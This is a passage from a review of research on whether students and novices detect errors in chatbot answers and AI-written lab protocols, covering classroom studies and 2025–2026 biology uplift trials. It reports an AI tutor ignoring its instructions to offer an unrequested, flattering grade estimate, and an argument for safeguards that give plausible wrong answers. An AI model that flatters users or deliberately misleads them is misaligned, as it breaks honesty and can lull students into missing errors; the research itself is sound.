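That relationship disappeared on the third question, which asked why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of stirred water gather in the middle. They do so because friction at the bottom sets up a secondary flow that carries them inwards. One of ChatGPT's answers incorrectly described the current pushing the paper upwards, after which the paper sank and came to rest in the middle through a "natural balancing of the currents". Students rated this answer's language about as highly as that of the correct answer,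 and its accuracy only slightly lower. Few of them had seen the problem before, so this question is the closest of the three to the situation of a beginner reading a protocol for an unfamiliar technique.

Students who thought an answer was well written also tended to think it was accurate, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60. Dahlkemper and colleagues infer that good language makes an answer seem more accurate. But believing an answer could also have led students to give it a higher language score. The score included how comprehensible the answer was, and people may find an explanation easier to follow when they already believe it.

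These answers came from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and some were crude. One explanation of the paper scraps, for example, relied on air bubbles. The ratings are weak evidence of how students would judge a current model's physics, but the effect of knowing the topic seems less likely to have changed.

### Judging flawed experiments without AI

For comparison, Hämmerle, Möller and colleagues (2026) tested whether school pupils could spot flaws in an experiment with no chatbot involved (*Investigating students' awareness of their own and others' deviations from controlled science experiments*). They randomly divided Austrian pupils in grades 7 and 8 into two groups and analysed the work of 127. One group built and ran an experiment to test whether wool or down insulates better. The other examined a fictitious classmate's experiment, in which the two set-ups wrongly differed in five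 ways, including the amount of ice and the water level.

Both groups then read an explanation of how to control variables and saw a correct example. They used a checklist to mark whether each variable had stayed the same in the two set-ups. Pupils recognised 85% of the classmate's errors and wrongly marked about 7% of the correct variables as errors. In their own experiments, they recognised only 43% of errors in handling materials, by far the most common kind, and a third of errors in choosing equipment.

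The comparison favoured the group judging the classmate, because the researchers had made the classmate's errors easy to see and had told the pupils that the experiment was faulty. The pupils' own errors were unplanned, and anyone who let the water levels differ was probably less likely than others to see that as a problem. The gap remained when Hämmerle and colleagues compared pupils on the same five types of error, but matching the types could not make the errors equally visible.

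The 85% shows how well young people with little training can do when they have just read the rule and have a list of where to apply it. The list has a row for water level, so a pupil doesn't have to realise that water level matters. A chatbot's protocol has no such list unless somebody makes one. A student who has spent half an hour asking for revisions may also stop seeing the protocol as somebody else's work, although no one seems to have tested that.

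### Whether students know how much AI swayed them

Students may rely on a chatbot more than they realise. Ren tested this in spring 2026 with 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university, who answered 24 multiple-choice problems on reasoning, data and the credibility of information. One group worked alone. A second group chose an answer, consulted GPT-5.4 and then gave a final answer. A third group did the same, but before finalising each answer they had to write down their own reason for it, which part of the AI's explanation was supported by evidence rather than fluent wording, and what would make them reject the recommendation.

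The model's recommendation was wrong about a third of the time. In those cases, students in the second group ended up with the same wrong answer 62.4% of the time. The three questions reduced this to 39.7%. Some of these students may have already picked the wrong option before seeing the advice, but that cannot easily explain the difference between the groups, because Ren assigned students at random.

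Overall, consulting the model still improved accuracy a little. Average accuracy was 65.8% for students working alone, 72.4% for those with only the model, and 75.1% for those with the model and the questions. Confidence rose by 1.5 points out of 100 among students working alone, 8.9 among those with only the model, and 5.6 among those with both.

Students' sense of how much the AI had influenced them matched their behaviour only weakly. The correlation between felt influence and giving the same answer as the AI was 0.24 in the second group and 0.51 in the third. Ren concludes that students in the second group tended to underestimate their reliance on the AI.

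That conclusion is less secure than the result on wrong advice because the published figures are inconsistent. Ren reports that final answers in the second group matched the AI's recommendation 59% of the time. Matches with wrong recommendations would account for about 21 of those 59 percentage points, leaving 38 for matches with right ones. Even if every student who rejected wrong advice then chose the right answer, that would add only 13 points, for a maximum accuracy of about 51%, but the reported accuracy is 72.4%. At least one figure must be wrong, and the measure of underestimation depends on the 59%. That measure also compares each student with the average of the two AI groups, so a negative score does not necessarily mean that a student underestimated the AI's influence in absolute terms.

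Experience with chatbots has no consistent effect in these studies. Ren found that students who used AI more often accepted more wrong advice, while those who rated their own AI literacy higher accepted less. Frequent users also did worse in Deutsch and Oca's survey. But in the statistics experiment, people with little chatbot experience reported fewer errors. Perhaps some familiarity helps people realise that a chatbot can be wrong, while heavy use makes accepting its answers a habit. None of the three studies was designed to test this explanation.

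### Remedies

Ren's questions are the most promising remedy in these experiments. They added about 18 seconds per problem, and students still often followed the AI when it was right. Similar questions could work with protocols. A student asked to give a reason for using phenolphthalein may realize that they don't have one and look it up. But people who ask for a complete procedure usually haven't come up with their own answer first, as Ren's students had.

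Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tried changing the chatbot instead. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors involving logical fallacies but did not lead them to use other resources more. This fits with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that length alone can raise confidence. Shortening a protocol would be riskier, because it might remove an instruction to calibrate equipment or work in a fume hood.

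The researchers also tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. When every reply carries a warning, people can't use the warnings to decide which replies to check, so they may just use the chatbot less. It would be more useful for the chatbot to express more uncertainty when an error is more likely, provided that it could estimate that likelihood well.

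An even simpler remedy is a general notice that the system can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested one with 270 seventh-graders in Tokyo, 252 of whom were present and included in the analysis. The pupils practised algebra with a program where a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Some were warned that Maddox could make mistakes and told to think critically about its guidance. The others were only asked to read Maddox's messages carefully.

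Pupils who saw the warning asked for more hints, averaging 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. The warning made no clear difference to how many mistakes they made or how long they took. All of Maddox's hints were correct, so the experiment could not show whether a warning helps anyone find an error. It is a little odd that pupils who had been warned about Maddox asked it for more help, but Nagashima and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted clarification or become less sure of themselves. A student who doubts a chatbot's protocol might similarly ask the same chatbot to confirm it, which is a weaker check than looking in a manual.

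More specific teaching about AI errors has had mixed results. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham and colleagues (2025) taught people the patterns in a model's failures. This helped them anticipate when the model was likely to be wrong, but did not make the person and model more accurate together. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils worked with a model on a science task, at least in the short term. Neither kind of teaching gives readers the subject knowledge they need to confirm an error. Exercises in which laboratory instructors ask students to find a chatbot's mistakes might teach both subject knowledge and how chatbots fail.

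### From statistics problems to protocols

A student reading a chatbot's protocol at home is more like the statistics learners than the engineering students. The material is often new, help is available but takes effort to use, and nobody asks the student to judge each line. The low reporting rate is therefore more relevant than the 92%, but it is not an estimate of how many protocol errors students would catch. A student in a laboratory course may have a manual, a partner and an instructor who checks the plan. They may also read more carefully if a mistake could waste an afternoon or cause an acid splash.

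Whether students notice an error also depends on what kind of error it is. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and found some absurd mistakes, such as a model mentioning birds and fish when discussing a table of dog and cat owners. Others were what the paper calls "silent" errors, convincing explanations that could leave a student with a wrong idea. The paper also found feedback that discussed two measures of correlation without mentioning that one of them is suitable for ranked data. A student would probably notice the birds and fish but accept the incomplete explanation of correlation. The wrong indicator and the missing standardisation are also silent errors.

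Asking students which errors they have encountered would not establish how often they miss errors that show no obvious sign. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students mostly described invented citations and facts. The paper suggests that this is partly because such errors are easy to verify. Yet without a checklist, only one of the ten NASA scientists noticed invented citation details.

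Planted errors may also be more frequent than real ones. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, human tutors found factual mistakes in only 5 of the 3,617 messages an AI tutor drafted. Test scores suggest that current models make mistakes far more often on difficult protocol tasks, but they may be nearly as reliable as the tutor on a routine dilution. A student who has received fifty good protocols has little reason to read the next one as carefully as would an experiment participant who has already caught two chatbot errors.

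The largest gap in this evidence is whether students notice omissions. In most of these experiments, people judged something that was present, such as a wrong fact or option. Dahlkemper and colleagues did ask students how complete each answer was, but they combined those ratings with the correctness ratings, so their results cannot show how often students notice that a procedure lacks a step.

Prior knowledge is the factor most likely to matter for protocols too. It helped students in the statistics, mathematics and physics experiments, though not on the hardest physics question. There is also some evidence from chemistry. *Generative AI as a lab partner* (Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and Enger, 2024) describes an earlier study in which students used ChatGPT to plan laboratory methods, and those with more theoretical and experimental knowledge used it more effectively than novices.

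## How students use chatbots in teaching laboratories

That earlier chemistry study, by Ruff, Franz and West (2024), is unusual because its students asked a chatbot for laboratory methods. The university students, who had little or no experience of such tools, used the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to help develop methods for laboratory proposals in analytical and inorganic chemistry. According to a summary by Kilde-Westberg and colleagues, the students struggled to get useful information about specific procedures, and ChatGPT often gave answers that were partly correct and partly vague or wrong.

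The students with more theoretical and practical knowledge got more out of ChatGPT, perhaps because someone who has used a technique before can fill in the details that a vague answer leaves out, or ask for them. They may have asked narrower questions and received better answers, without necessarily catching more of ChatGPT's errors.

Araújo and Saúde (2024) examined the protocols a class might receive if its teacher, rather than its students, asked a chatbot for them. They had ChatGPT propose protocols for the five laboratory activities that Portugal requires in 11th-grade chemistry. They found the language clear but warned about accuracy and suitability, particularly on safety and sustainability. The study is included in Coe College's *Large Language Model (LLM) and Generative Pre-trained Transformer (GPT) References*.

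### Seven groups and a floating bead

Kilde-Westberg and colleagues' own study shows in more detail what students do with a chatbot's answers. In March 2024 they filmed 19 Swedish high school students, six groups of three and one student working alone, who spent 43 to 56 minutes measuring the speed of sound. Two small loudspeakers, facing each other one above the other, produce a standing wave, which is a fixed pattern of loud and quiet zones. As a student lowers the upper speaker, a polystyrene bead resting on the lower one jumps up and floats each time a quiet zone reaches the right height. Students use the distances between the speakers at these moments to find the wavelength, then multiply it by the frequency to get the speed of sound.

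The printed instructions described the measurements precisely but left out the equations, so that most groups would need ChatGPT for the analysis. The students also had their textbooks and formula books. A researcher stayed in the room but did not answer questions about the physics.

Only two groups asked ChatGPT how to carry out the experiment, and neither got a usable procedure. Group 5 misread the instruction to vary the distance between the speakers and asked how to adjust the frequency instead. The reply did not match their apparatus, so the students went back to the printed instructions. Group 2 asked how to perform an experiment on wavelength and the speed of sound. ChatGPT did not explain how to take measurements with their equipment, but its answer helped them see which concepts mattered.

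Students can spot a bad procedure when it plainly doesn't fit their equipment. They would not discover this way that phenolphthalein is the wrong indicator for the ammonia titration, since many teaching laboratories stock it.

Group 6, third-year students in the most advanced of the three physics courses, used ChatGPT most successfully. ChatGPT gave them two formulas for the speed of sound. One gave about 2,000 metres per second and the other about 344, and they chose the second because it seemed more reasonable. The rejected formula had the right form, but ChatGPT had given the gas constant in the wrong units. One student guessed afterwards that units might be the problem.

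This group could reject a value of 2,000 because they knew roughly how fast sound travels. Using the same check, they would probably have accepted a formula that was wrong by 5%.

Group 6 also asked similar questions in new chats to see whether the answers agreed. This can reveal answers that vary between attempts, but not a mistake that the model makes consistently. Deutsch and Oca's two wrong physics answers were consistent mistakes.

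### Careful questions, wrong explanation

Group 4 was less successful, although these second-year students had collected and analysed their data without difficulty. When they discussed why the bead floats, they began to suspect that waves from the two speakers sometimes strengthen each other, which was a step towards the correct explanation. They asked ChatGPT four questions and compared its answers with what they knew and had seen, but settled instead on the idea that air particles push the bead up from below.

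That had been one student's original guess. As in the statistics experiment, a misleading answer may have been more persuasive because it agreed with what a student already believed. Kilde-Westberg and colleagues attribute the outcome mainly to the group's lack of knowledge about waves. The students knew to ask follow-up questions but could not judge the answers.

In Group 3, a student asked for an explanation suitable for high school, and ChatGPT compared the floating bead to balls kept in the air by blowing on them from below. The group was satisfied with this explanation, but the apparatus was evidence against it. Blowing from below would not require a second speaker or explain why the bead floats only at certain distances. Nobody had asked the students to test the explanation against the apparatus.

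The students in Group 5 struggled to calculate the speed of sound from their measurements and then asked ChatGPT for its value at 22 °C. They accepted its answer, 344 metres per second, in place of their own result. One student described such answers as "a good average of previous research results". The answer was correct, so a count of missed errors would not include this case, but the students gave up the chance to find out whether their measurements were any good.

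Interviews with the groups suggest that many students were suspicious of the wrong things. Before the session, every group said that chatbots were poor at mathematics but could help explain concepts. Afterwards, most said that ChatGPT's answers had seemed reliable and that they saw no need to check the theoretical ones. But a conceptual explanation misled Groups 3 and 4, although Group 4 had stressed beforehand that facts should be checked against reputable sources.

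Kilde-Westberg and colleagues think that understanding how chatbots work can partly make up for not knowing the subject. They note that Groups 4 and 6 differed greatly in their knowledge of sound, yet both used ChatGPT productively during the analysis, while most groups that saw it as a knowledgeable person struggled. The idea is reasonable, but seven groups are too few to separate knowledge of AI from general ability in physics. The student working alone had a similar understanding of chatbots to Groups 4 and 6 but still struggled, mainly with an unfamiliar online calculator.

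Groups 4 and 6 used dimensional analysis as one of their checks, testing whether the units on the two sides of an equation match. Wavelength in metres times frequency per second gives metres per second, which is a unit of speed, so the equation for wave speed passes. Students learn this skill in physics lessons and can use it without knowing anything about language models. It doesn't help them check an explanation in words, which is where Group 4 went wrong.

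GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably explain the floating bead correctly. Kilde-Westberg and colleagues expected newer models to help more groups succeed, but thought their general conclusions would still hold. The study is therefore more useful as evidence of students' checking habits than of the particular mistakes they accepted.

### A chatbot that reviews the student's plan

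More advanced students sometimes use a chatbot to check a procedure they wrote themselves. *Generative AI in Higher Education Laboratory Learning* (Tuveri and Riggio, 2026) describes an example from a Master's-level astrophysics laboratory at the University of Cagliari in Italy. Students had to plan an observation of a star whose brightness varies, measure it against nearby stars, and write a report. They could consult AstroTutor, a version of ChatGPT that the course team had supplied with course materials and instructed not to grade work or write reports.

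Seven students attended the course and five used the tutor. Tuveri and Riggio studied five chat logs from three of them, along with three group reports and three questionnaires.

One student pasted a complete observing plan into AstroTutor and asked whether it was adequate and what was missing. The plan already covered exposure times, visibility, and the choice of a comparison star, whose brightness should stay constant. AstroTutor suggested stating the assumptions more clearly and checking after the observation that the comparison star had been steady. It also recommended explaining how atmospheric blurring affected the size of the area over which the student would measure the star's light, and allowing for noise sources that the simplified exposure calculation left out.

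These are mostly omissions, which people find hard to notice in a finished procedure. The group's final report covered several of the same points, including a check on the comparison star. Tuveri and Riggio do not claim that AstroTutor prompted these additions, because the lecturer, other students or course requirements could have done so. The exchange suggests that a chatbot can be useful for finding omissions in a procedure, as long as the student can judge which suggestions are worth following.

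After reviewing the plan, AstroTutor also suggested, despite its instructions, that the plan might earn 28 to 30 out of 30. It did not have the instructor's grading criteria. A student who sees such a high estimate might well stop looking for problems, although the study did not test whether this student did.

Another student noticed a flaw in one of AstroTutor's formulas. Astronomers express the difference in brightness between two stars as *m*₁ − *m*₂ = −2.5 log₁₀(*F*₁/*F*₂), where *m* is a star's magnitude and *F* is the amount of light received from it. AstroTutor had written the right-hand side as a difference between two logarithms. Both versions give the same number if *F*₁ and *F*₂ are in the same units, but strictly, a logarithm should be taken only of a number without units, and the units cancel only in the ratio.

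The student caught a fine point that would probably not have affected any result. The lecturer had emphasised that the expression should stay as a single logarithm of a ratio, so the student knew what to look for. The same student might not find an error the lecturer had never mentioned. Another user reported "too many hallucinations" in AstroTutor's definitions of physical concepts and felt the need to check them against other sources.

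### More questions, mixed results

Chemical engineering students at Louisiana State University asked ChatGPT more questions while preparing for an experiment than later on, mostly about equipment, operation and reporting. The students, described by Sun and Griffin in *How Shall Language Model Apply to University Lab Teaching?*, were volunteers in an engineering measurement course where groups spend three weeks on an experiment and a fourth presenting it. The Swedish students turned to ChatGPT mainly after collecting their data. They had precise printed instructions for the measurements and less than an hour to work, so the difference may come from the assignments rather than the students.

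Sun and Griffin found no clear relationship between how many questions students asked and how well they did. One group leader used ChatGPT to prepare herself and her team very well. Another asked many questions but "made a terrible mistake" in an experiment on the boiling of water and methanol mixtures. Sun and Griffin do not explain what went wrong or whether ChatGPT contributed, so the case does not show that a student followed bad advice.

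A two-person group asked only six questions and did very well. Their assignment was to describe the mixture with the two-suffix Margules equation, which uses a single coefficient for how far two liquids depart from ideal behaviour and treats both liquids symmetrically. The students saw that their results were not symmetrical and decided that the three-suffix version, which allows for a difference between the liquids, might fit their data better than the assigned one.

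The number of questions a student asks a chatbot is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. A student may ask thirty questions because they are checking every answer or because they are lost. Sun and Griffin conclude that they need more cases.

### Doubts about accuracy

Surveys of students' attitudes cover more ordinary chatbot use but provide less detail about particular errors. In *Chemistry Students’ Artificial Intelligence Literacy through their Critical Reflections of Chatbot Responses*, Young, Dawood and Lewis (2024) asked students in a first general chemistry course and an upper-level elective open-ended questions. They classed the students by whether they had reservations about chatbots. Students tended to reason either from how useful a chatbot was or from concerns about its accuracy, though many fell between the two.

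Students with such reservations can still accept errors, as Group 4 in the Swedish study did when it adopted a wrong explanation. But a student who cares mainly about usefulness might spot a bad dilution immediately because they have done the calculation dozens of times.

Graduate students can also be too confident in a chatbot's answers. *Large Language Models for Education* (2025) describes ChemTAsk, a chatbot that answered questions using the materials of a graduate course. Students who used it generally thought its answers were correct, but the researchers found errors when they tested it themselves. They infer that students did not always recognise incorrect answers. That is plausible, but the students may not have received the errors that the researchers found. In the students' conversations, the researchers saw no incorrect answers except obvious misreadings of the question, and they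 suggest that any other errors may have been subtle.

One student said it was much easier to ask ChemTAsk than to get help from a real teaching assistant. But a teaching assistant who hears a student's question may also notice that the student has misunderstood the experiment, and students who ask a chatbot instead lose that check. A teacher who heard Group 5's question about adjusting the frequency would have known at once that the students had misread the instructions.

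*How AI Helped My Students Understand Procedures and Summarize Information* describes using AI in an inorganic chemistry course to help students understand general methods of synthesis and interpret safety data sheets, the documents that list a chemical's hazards. The instructor reports that students understood more, were better prepared and engaged more with safety. Students who understand why a step is there are more likely to notice when it is missing, but better preparation doesn't show how many errors they catch.

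### Why missed errors go uncounted

None of these studies measured automation bias while students prepared for a laboratory session. To measure it, researchers could give some students a chatbot's procedure with known errors, have others prepare from a manual, and collect both groups' plans before an instructor corrects them. Comparing the plans would help separate mistakes that came from the chatbot from those students would have made anyway. It could also show whether students left out a necessary step because the chatbot did.

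Kilde-Westberg and colleagues came closest to having the necessary records, with video of every session and complete chat histories. However, they aimed to explore how students used ChatGPT, not to count every error in its replies and follow what happened to each one. They also had no groups working without a chatbot, so there is no way to tell, for example, whether Group 2, which had to collect its data twice, would have managed better with only a textbook.

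Chat logs alone leave out even more. Tuveri and Riggio point out that a log does not record a student's silent reasoning, conversations with other students or help from the instructor. A student who reads a wrong answer, recognises the error and closes the window leaves the same log as one who believes the answer. Students may also use several chatbots. One of the astrophysics reports included a figure made with Google's Gemini, which would not appear in AstroTutor's logs.

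In the statistics experiment with the 15% reporting rate, researchers could count missed errors because they had planted them. A laboratory instructor could hardly plant an error that might injure someone. Researchers could avoid that risk by planting errors only in written plans and correcting them before anyone started work.

Supervision in ordinary laboratory courses also prevents some errors from having consequences. In the Swedish study, the researcher stepped in during the first five minutes with three groups who did not understand how to move the speakers and might have broken the apparatus. At Louisiana State, groups submitted a status outline in each of the first three weeks and a preliminary report in the second week, which gave staff several chances to catch mistakes. A course may therefore avoid accidents because of its staff rather than because students can check a chatbot's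 advice, and a doctoral student working alone in the evening does not have the same protection.

### Wrong answers in the classroom

None of these accounts includes a confirmed case of a student carrying out a wrong laboratory procedure from a chatbot. The clearest classroom incident involves a calculation. *Reflecting on ChatGPT in Our Chemistry Classroom*, published by the American Association of Chemistry Teachers, describes teachers asking students to use ChatGPT while reviewing the gas laws. If a student asked for help with Charles's law and then with Boyle's law in the same conversation, ChatGPT applied the same relationship between variables to both and gave a wrong answer.

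Under Charles's law, the volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its absolute temperature. Boyle's law applies at constant temperature, when volume is inversely proportional to pressure. Someone who used direct proportion for a Boyle's law problem would conclude that doubling the pressure doubles the volume, when it halves it. A student who had squeezed a sealed syringe might find that result odd.

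The teachers also found that many students who were struggling with the material needed help writing their questions, which left these students among the least able to get a correct explanation from ChatGPT. They often found it easier to show these students the class notes or work through an example on the whiteboard.

The teachers also made a mistake in their account, describing Boyle's law as a relationship between pressure and temperature instead of pressure and volume. At constant volume, pressure rises in proportion to absolute temperature, just as volume does in Charles's law, so ChatGPT's assumption would have been correct for the relationship they describe. They presumably meant pressure and volume, but a student reading the account would need to know the gas laws to realise that.

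## Trials of beginners working from AI advice

Teaching staff stop many mistakes before they do damage, so classroom studies reveal little about how people manage with only a chatbot. Two studies from 2026 come closer to showing this. Both tested whether AI could help untrained people do biology that someone might misuse. They gave people with little or no biology experience a choice of leading AI models and compared them with similar people who had only the internet. One study took place in a working laboratory and the other on computers, and their results seem at first to conflict. Neither study counted how many of the models' errors the beginners caught.

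### Eight weeks without a teacher

Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, recruited 153 people from the Boston area for a laboratory study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most were undergraduates and that none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

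The trial ran from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI models, but no protocols. For each of five tasks, the researchers stated a goal, and participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

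The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. Four participants with AI models completed all three, as did five without them.

| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
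| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The strongest evidence that models helped comes from cell culture, where the group with models succeeded more often than the group without them (P = 0.059). If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time. The researchers had decided in advance to test only for a benefit, and a test that also allowed for harm would have given a higher P value. However, the gap was wider among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), and the group with models succeeded about six days earlier on average.

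The trial was too small to show whether models helped with the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

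People with models also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was larger with models than without. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts towards every earlier one in the same task.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with a strong forecasting record, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the success rates for the core sequence. The median prediction for the group with models was 27%, about five times the real figure. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% with models and 30% without, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference from the other forecasters could be chance. Perhaps people who have used a technique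 for years forget how much of it they learned by doing it. A supervisor who makes the same misjudgement might approve a chatbot's protocol that a trained person could follow but a first-year student could not.

### Wrong materials

Hong and colleagues read the participants' conversations with the models and found that people could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that the models often named the wrong materials for cloning. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones.

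The researchers suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to think of a good follow-up question. This is a conjecture, because the trial did not record whether participants doubted, looked up or followed each piece of wrong advice.

In support, Hong and colleagues cite changes in participants' opinions. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. But participants who lost faith in the models may well have noticed errors, if only after an experiment failed. The surveys are at least as consistent with beginners missing errors when they read the advice and discovering them in the lab as with beginners never discovering them.

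Checking the conjecture properly would take a great deal of reading, because participants with access to models each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 60,000 in total over the trial. In an article for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors lists finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of text as an unsolved problem for such studies.

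Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, started with one decision in the cloning task that had a known right answer. Their analysis, a joint project of the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, compared the conversations with the participants' laboratory notebooks. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested any materials had requested the right ones, but many of them had asked for several options that happened to include the right ones. In their last attempt at the task, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

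The other 31 were therefore still working from a plan that could not work when they gave up or ran out of time. They could repeat the task as often as they liked and have anything they made analyzed within a day. That number is the closest either study comes to counting the errors beginners failed to correct, but it isn't a detection rate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, but some participants may have misread correct advice. Others may have suspected the materials without knowing what to use instead, as a student might distrust the phenolphthalein in the ammonia titration but never think of methyl red.

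The recount also changes the original comparison between the groups. If the researchers accepted any request that included the right materials, the similar rates of correct requests could hide a difference in what people later used. The notebook figures above cover only the group with models, so they can't show whether those participants chose better or worse than people who relied on web pages and videos.

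Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so wrong plans were not the only obstacle. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who choose materials well may also carry out the steps more carefully.

### Comparing beginners with beginners

Hong and colleagues tested whether models helped people more if they already had some biology experience, and found no clear sign of it. But the trial was unlikely to detect such a difference even if one existed, so the result is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter when someone works from AI advice.

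The researchers measured experience on a scale from 0 to 30, and the average score was 4.4 in one group and 5.0 in the other. They ran the test only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. On the part of the scale that covers cell culture, the average was about half a point out of six. The test therefore compared people with no experience of the technique with people who had almost none. The trial's entry rules excluded anyone who could have served as a trainee or a specialist in these techniques.

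The estimate was also very imprecise. For each standard deviation of extra experience, the benefit from models (measured as an odds ratio) changed by a factor of 0.68, with a plausible range from 0.34 to 1.36. So models might have helped the least experienced people much more than the others, or somewhat less.

Scores on a test of reasoning with patterns and shapes predicted success better than biology experience did. People who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. The participants who took the test averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population, so they were probably better than most people at working things out. An average novice might do worse than they did.

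### The same models on written and computer tasks

The second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), involved no laboratory work. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten of them, whose degrees were mostly in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or technology and could program. They typically completed one long computing task each, either with or without models.

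Accuracy rose from about 5% among beginners without models to just over 17% among those with them, a little more than threefold. This is a large gain, although the beginners with models still got most of the answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of being right by the other's.

The scores are low partly because of the test format. In three of the tests, people had to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and someone guessing at random has at most a one in 16 chance of getting the whole list right.

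Expert scores were available for four of the tests, and beginners with models beat the experts on three. On practical questions about working with human pathogens, beginners scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while the experts scored 31.0%. On virology troubleshooting, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while the experts scored 22.2%. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, at 32.5% against 25.3% for beginners with models.

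The conditions favoured the beginners. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues, whereas the beginners had up to 90 minutes on each of these three tests. As with other expert baselines on protocol tests, the format and the time limit may explain much of the experts' score. Experts with the same models and the same 90 minutes might have regained a clear lead, but the study had no such group. The comparison included only ten beginners, and some participants in the study had evaluated AI models before, which most students have not.

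Access to models gave participants no advantage on a long virology task for which everyone received the key published paper. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result needs some caution because the task's instructions accidentally left out a required section. Zhang and colleagues think models did not help because participants already had the relevant source and only had to interpret it. A student with the right laboratory manual is in a similar position.

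### Beginners who got in the way

The models often scored higher alone than beginners who could consult them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the beginners 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the question set that includes ProtocolQA, the models scored 60.5% and the beginners 42.2%. On the pathogen test, the beginners and the average model both scored about 41%.

These beginners often scored lower than the models they consulted, even though they could have copied the models' answers. They may have left out something important when paraphrasing a question, consulted a weaker model when a stronger one was available, or rejected a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues did not separate these causes, but they found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. About half the participants with models expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers,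 and a beginner has few good ways to decide between two fluent explanations.

The beginners' scepticism probably lowered their scores on questions like these. Relying too little on a model does the most harm when the model is far more accurate than the user. The result has little bearing on review by a specialist, who might reject only the bad answers.

People with access to models did outscore the best model alone on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, by 27.8% to 21.1%. The test consists of very hard questions and covers more than biology. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is more valuable on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found some of the test's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

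### Confidence

People with models were more confident than people without them every time the researchers asked. This was partly justified, since they were right more often, but both groups were badly overconfident. When people with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models.

A supervisor who asks a beginner "are you sure about this step?" would therefore learn something from the answer, but not nearly enough to skip checking the step. The supervisor would also need to know whether the beginner had used a model, because beginners with and without a model differed in accuracy at the same stated confidence.

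In the study, 83.1% of participants with AI models tried to verify the output at least once. This percentage and others in the same set correspond to a total of 77, which is more than the 57 people in the study, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once. An AI model produced the figure by sorting participants' written comments. The figure includes attempts of any quality, from asking a second chatbot to finding the original paper and reading the methods.

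Zhang and colleagues also argue that a plausible wrong answer may obstruct a would-be attacker more than a refusal. Unlike an obvious refusal, it can send people down a dead end while raising their confidence. The argument depends on beginners failing to recognise that such answers are wrong. If it is right, a safeguard that gives these answers would also mislead an honest student who triggered it by accident.

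### Why the laboratory gains were smaller

Even the upper end of Hong and colleagues' range, a 2.6-fold gain, is below the gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured. Differences in the work itself matter more to this gap than differences between the models. Both studies relied mainly on systems from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the models cannot explain much of it.

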